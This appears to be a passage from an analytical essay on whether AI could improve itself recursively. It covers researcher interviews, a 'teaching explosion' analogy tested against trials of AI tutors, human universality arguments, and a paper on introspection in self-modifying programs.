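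Whether the gains keep up depends heavily on how small an experiment can be and still give a useful answer. A company with a third as much computing power for research as it used to train its largest model cannot repeat that training even once. If results from experiments a thousandth of the size carry over to the full-size model, it can run about 333 of them. Whitfill and Wu treat this size ratio as fixed. If AI systems learned to draw reliable conclusions from smaller experiments than people can, they could run more of them on the same processors, and computing power would limit research less.

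The TasteVal results suggest that better judgment can replace some computing power, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts with less than half their computing time. But the tasks were small, so they do not show whether a model can predict what will work in the largest training runs, where mistakes are most expensive.

### What AI researchers expect

People who build AI systems also disagree about these questions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

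Two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. Computing power was the most common constraint, mentioned in 11 interviews, while five mentioned data. Some saw computing power as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought it might prevent an explosion. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad.

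Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Company researchers said they had watched progress overturn one sceptical argument after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can harm a person's reputation. Participants pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate.

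The study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and did not choose them at random. They found ten through personal recommendations and professional contacts, and most of the others through papers or workshops on related subjects. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the participants already worked on or thought about the subject, so their answers cannot show that most AI researchers would agree.

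Some of the participants may also have changed their minds since. Several said that progress on longer programming tasks would affect their views, and one suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours. In the six months after the interviews began, METR's highest published time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 12.

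## Teaching compared with building, and whether machines differ from people

Teachers sometimes produce people more able than themselves, so an argument like Good's might apply to teaching. A teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion suggested this to Chalmers, who wrote the argument out in Good's style. A superteacher is a person trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would then "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion". People have trained teachers for thousands of years without one, so at least one step of the argument must fail for teaching. If the same step fails for programming, there is less reason to expect an explosion there.

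### Where the argument fails for teaching

The argument assumes that people can teach a superteacher. Chalmers thought this was far from clear, because schools can train ordinary teachers, but no simple extension of their methods would obviously produce a teacher better than all others. If nobody has ever taught a superteacher, the lack of an explosion is not evidence about the later steps.

An ordinary teacher can easily have a pupil who becomes a better teacher, just as Ashby's father could raise a chess champion. This is much harder for the best teachers if most of what makes them exceptional does not pass to their pupils. Suppose the average teacher scores 100, the best scores 180, and pupils who become teachers keep, on average, half of their teacher's advantage over the average. The best teacher's pupils will average 140, the next generation 120 and the one after that 110. Some individuals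 will do much better, but each generation has to produce most of its outstanding teachers afresh.

This step has already succeeded for contest programming. The winning system's skill will not drift back towards the average, because its makers can copy it exactly and start the next round from the copy.

A teaching explosion would also need something like the proportionality thesis. Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10 per cent better has pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and thought the claim arguably fails even in ordinary cases. But nobody has established proportionality for programming either, so teaching and programming may be similar in this respect, which would weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion.

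Chalmers suggested that as teachers became extraordinary, the capacity of the pupil's brain might make diminishing returns inevitable. A model can also stop improving with further training, but its developers can then build a larger one, whereas a teacher cannot give a pupil a larger brain.

### How far better teaching raises people

Several recent randomized trials of AI tutors indicate roughly how much pupils gain from better teaching. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses. The tools included tutors, coaches that asked students questions, and simulated people for them to interview. The trial covered 55 classes and 7,200 students. Some classes, chosen at random, began using the tools at once, while others waited a term. Students could not use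 AI on the exams that measured learning.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half their mathematics lessons, and pupils worked on it in pairs. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied struggling pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Some year groups used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions.

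In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) ran a much shorter experiment. They gave each of 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Before and after that hour, everyone took a test modelled on the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 universities | At least one term | Courses without the new tools | 0.32 standard deviations |
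| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Two school years | Usual remedial sessions | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year |
| GRE practice | One hour | Unrelated videos | About 6 percentage points |

A gain of 0.32 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. That is a good result for education, similar to the average for human tutoring, which Oreopoulos and Low put at about 0.3. The 0.32 estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59.

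A gain of 0.3 standard deviations is still small compared with the differences between people. If an ability follows a bell curve, someone who is one in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. Average pupils would need 16 rounds of such gains to reach that level, even if each gain added fully to the last. If each round meant training a new generation of teachers for 20 years, this would take more than three centuries. None of these trials tested whether a second round adds as much as the first, and they measured what students learned in their subjects, not how well those students could teach.

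The GRE experiment also gives some reason to doubt that students gain in proportion to their tutor's ability. Students with AI tutors gained 0.6 percentage points less than those with human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues counted this as equivalent, although they could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that cost seven cents a session, also matched the human tutors. Students gained about as much with GPT-5.5 Pro, at over $21 a session, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash, at a twentieth of the price. An hour may be too short to show the benefit of a better tutor. The experiment also had no group that practised alone, so some of the gain may come from practice.

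Pupils also have to make an effort. In Tennessee, the typical pupil sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and asked for its help in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to other researchers' estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes another trial, with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, in which those with AI help answered more accurately but attempted fewer questions. A neural network cannot skip training examples in this way, because the training program adjusts it after every batch.

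Giving teachers better tools does not necessarily make them better teachers. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports a randomized trial in which pupils became less motivated after their teachers received an AI assistant, and pupils of the weaker teachers also did worse in their final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suggested teachers might be using AI as a crutch. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers said Gemini had expanded their knowledge and shown them new ways to teach familiar topics, but the trial did not measure whether they taught better without it.

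Northcutt and colleagues propose a modern version of the teaching explosion, which they call recursive human self-improvement. For it to work, a teaching technology has to make people more capable, more capable people have to use the technology better, and this better use has to keep producing gains. Their experiment tested only the first condition.

In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while those who began one below gained about 0.06. This could be because ability helps people gain more ability, but the pupils differed before the trial began, and the stronger ones may simply have been better readers. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to raise some pupils' ability first and then see whether they learn more from the next set of lessons.

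### What machines have that pupils lack

People can copy a trained program in minutes, along with everything it has learned, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. Hall noted that people take years to grow up and then about a decade to become expert in a field. But copying only produces equals, so it cannot by itself make G′ greater than G. It becomes important once a better system exists, because its makers can run thousands of copies without having to produce the improvement again.

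Machines can also run faster. Hall imagined a human-level program running 1,000 times as fast as a person, which he expected to be possible after ten years of hardware progress. He thought it could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He also thought it could read a book in one second, which seems too fast, since one second at that speed equals less than 17 minutes of human reading. Greater speed shortens each generation, but it may not help a program that can't take the next step. Hall wondered whether a fast program with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would start improving itself.

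More hardware can speed up a program and let it search further ahead. It also lets developers train a larger network that solves problems a smaller one could not. This can help people build something better than themselves, and teachers have no equivalent. But size alone is not enough, as suggested by the Neanderthals, whose brains were larger than those of modern humans.

Developers can edit any part of a program, which helps them build one that exceeds their own ability if they can find changes that improve it. Such changes are hard to find in a neural network, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so developers more often edit the training method or the software around the model.

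Chalmers also considered enhancing human brains with genetic changes, drugs, surgery, implants or education. He expected the slow speed of biological processing, and perhaps the brain's architecture, to limit these methods, so brain enhancement would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Human reproduction is not currently an extendible method, though he allowed that genetic engineering might make it one. Even then, each generation would take about 20 years to grow up, and it would be unethical to discard the children who turned out worse.

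Developers can test thousands of variants of a program, often within hours, so they can use search with a checker. For the first step, this is probably the most important difference from teaching. Testing teaching methods takes far longer. A simple trial needs nearly 1,600 pupils in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations. Testing a thousand methods this way would require more than three million pupils, and each test might last a term. The difference is smaller for the most expensive part of AI development, because a company cannot train thousands of versions of its largest model either.

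### Culture, science and universal minds

People also improve without any change to their brains. The economist Robin Hanson told Chalmers that his conclusion was too weak to be significant, because human intelligence would eventually reach any level anyway. Hanson cited cultural development and the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade.

Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time this would take. At three points per decade, scores would rise 90 points in 300 years. Chalmers thought this might produce people at the level of AI+, but not the far higher level of AI++. Hanson observed that human communities had advanced roughly that much over the past 100,000 years, and suggested that faster growth today could produce another such advance within centuries. Chalmers found no argument for such an enormous acceleration.

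Chalmers seems right about speed in his reply, and he may even concede too much, since nobody knows whether IQ scores can keep rising for 300 years or whether intelligence would rise with them. But Hanson's argument does make people and machines seem less different. Culture preserves what earlier generations achieved, which is part of what copying does for programs. Newton and Leibniz had to invent calculus, but teenagers now learn it from teachers who have no special mathematical talent. Teaching has therefore let knowledge accumulate over a long time, though it has not produced an explosion of teaching ability.

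Machines can benefit from culture too. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn worried that AI would lack the culture that human intelligence depends on, and Chalmers answered that developers could surround an AI system with other intelligent systems. Language models already learn from an enormous record of human culture, which is how they outdo individual people who contributed to it.

Hall made the strongest case for human institutions. A person memorizes facts slowly, probably has a limited memory, and grows old and dies. The scientific community does not have these limits, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn in the long run. It can also correct mistakes that its members persist in. Most geologists resisted Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, but their field eventually accepted it.

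Hall also used this argument to support machine self-improvement. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, he reasoned, they can build a community of them that works like the scientific community. These machines would not need a fundamentally different kind of mind. Because self-improvement would require a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists, he expected any takeoff to happen more slowly than some people imagined.

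But the lack of a ceiling does not guarantee fast progress. Science could continue forever while each discovery takes more work than the last. Science has also gained more people and better instruments over time, so its history doesn't clearly show what a community with a fixed number of people and fixed instruments could achieve.

The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds are universal, meaning that people can understand anything that any mind can, given enough time and memory. On this view, machines could be faster and remember more, but they could not have ideas that people could never understand. Hall similarly concluded that machines would differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

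The idea resembles universality in computing, which means that any general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do this too. But if a chess program needs a billion simple calculations to choose a move, a person doing one calculation a second would take about 32 years to choose the same move. In a sense this person can play as well as the program, but not under a normal time limit.

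Deutsch's claim is also stronger than this, because following a program's instructions does not require understanding why its moves are good. Hall offered some support for it, pointing out that mathematicians have learned to reason about four-dimensional objects and predict their properties, even though people cannot picture them. He acknowledged that many people reach a limit when they study mathematics or music, although some polymaths seem able to learn anything.

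Even if Deutsch is right that human minds are universal, people can still be at a takeoff point. A machine that is faster and remembers more may far exceed people in an ability under any realistic limit on time and resources. Universal minds can also differ greatly in how well they use their time. A chess beginner and a grandmaster have equally universal minds, but the grandmaster can win in minutes. Universality does give people a better chance of understanding what they have built, though perhaps only long after the machine has advanced further.

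### Whether a maker has to understand itself

Aleksander's objection that a maker needs complete self-knowledge would apply to machines as well as people. Chalmers replied by pointing to machine learning, and added that understanding could come afterwards, because people who had emulated a brain could easily experiment on it. Developers have since trained systems that beat the best contest programmers, although nobody has a complete theory of how people program. They therefore didn't need complete self-knowledge to exceed people at this, but a machine might still need it to keep improving itself.

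Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for self-improvement. They expect a system below it to stall or get worse when it tries to improve itself, while a system above it may be able to keep improving. They define the threshold by introspection, meaning a system's ability to simulate its own operation, not consciousness.

Their construction uses a theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code without anybody supplying it from outside. The program does this with a description of itself, much as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine did. Zhang and colleagues combine three operations:

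f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T.

Here f_T simulates a program for at most T steps, V evaluates the result, and M modifies the program's code. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program applies all three to itself. For example, a program could run a copy of itself on some problems, count the correct answers and change the code responsible for its mistakes. Without the limit of T steps, a program that tried to simulate itself might never finish.

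Zhang and colleagues proved that a self-contained program can direct changes to every part of itself only if it has such a description and a way to interpret it. They also proved that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. The introspection threshold remains a conjecture, and they acknowledge that crossing it would not guarantee better performance, which also depends on how the system evaluates and modifies itself.

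They argue that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly, but researchers disagree about whether they have any special access to their own workings. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. In another, models were no better at estimating their own temperature setting than another model's. No established evidence shows that deployed models can read and control their own weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, which would take up far more space than a model can read at once.

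Zhang and colleagues note that many self-improvement systems stop getting better after a few rounds, which would fit a threshold for introspection. But they also cite research showing that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The lack of a reliable checker could explain why the systems stall, even if no such threshold exists.

Their theorem also concerns a system that can change every part of itself, whereas a takeoff point requires only that a maker build something better. People lack a complete description of their own brains, so they would fail the introspection test, yet they have built systems that beat them at contest programming. A machine could likewise train a separate successor without simulating itself.

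How severe the limit is for machines depends on what counts as part of the system. A language model by itself may have no access to its weights, but a company stores them in files, along with the programs that trained it. An agent with permission to use those files could copy the model, change its training and test the result without reading every weight. Zhang and colleagues' framework allows for such a larger system, as long as its description covers every part that it might need to change. That condition may be easier to meet for machines than for people, because engineers have an exact copy of a model's weights, and nobody has anything comparable for a human brain.
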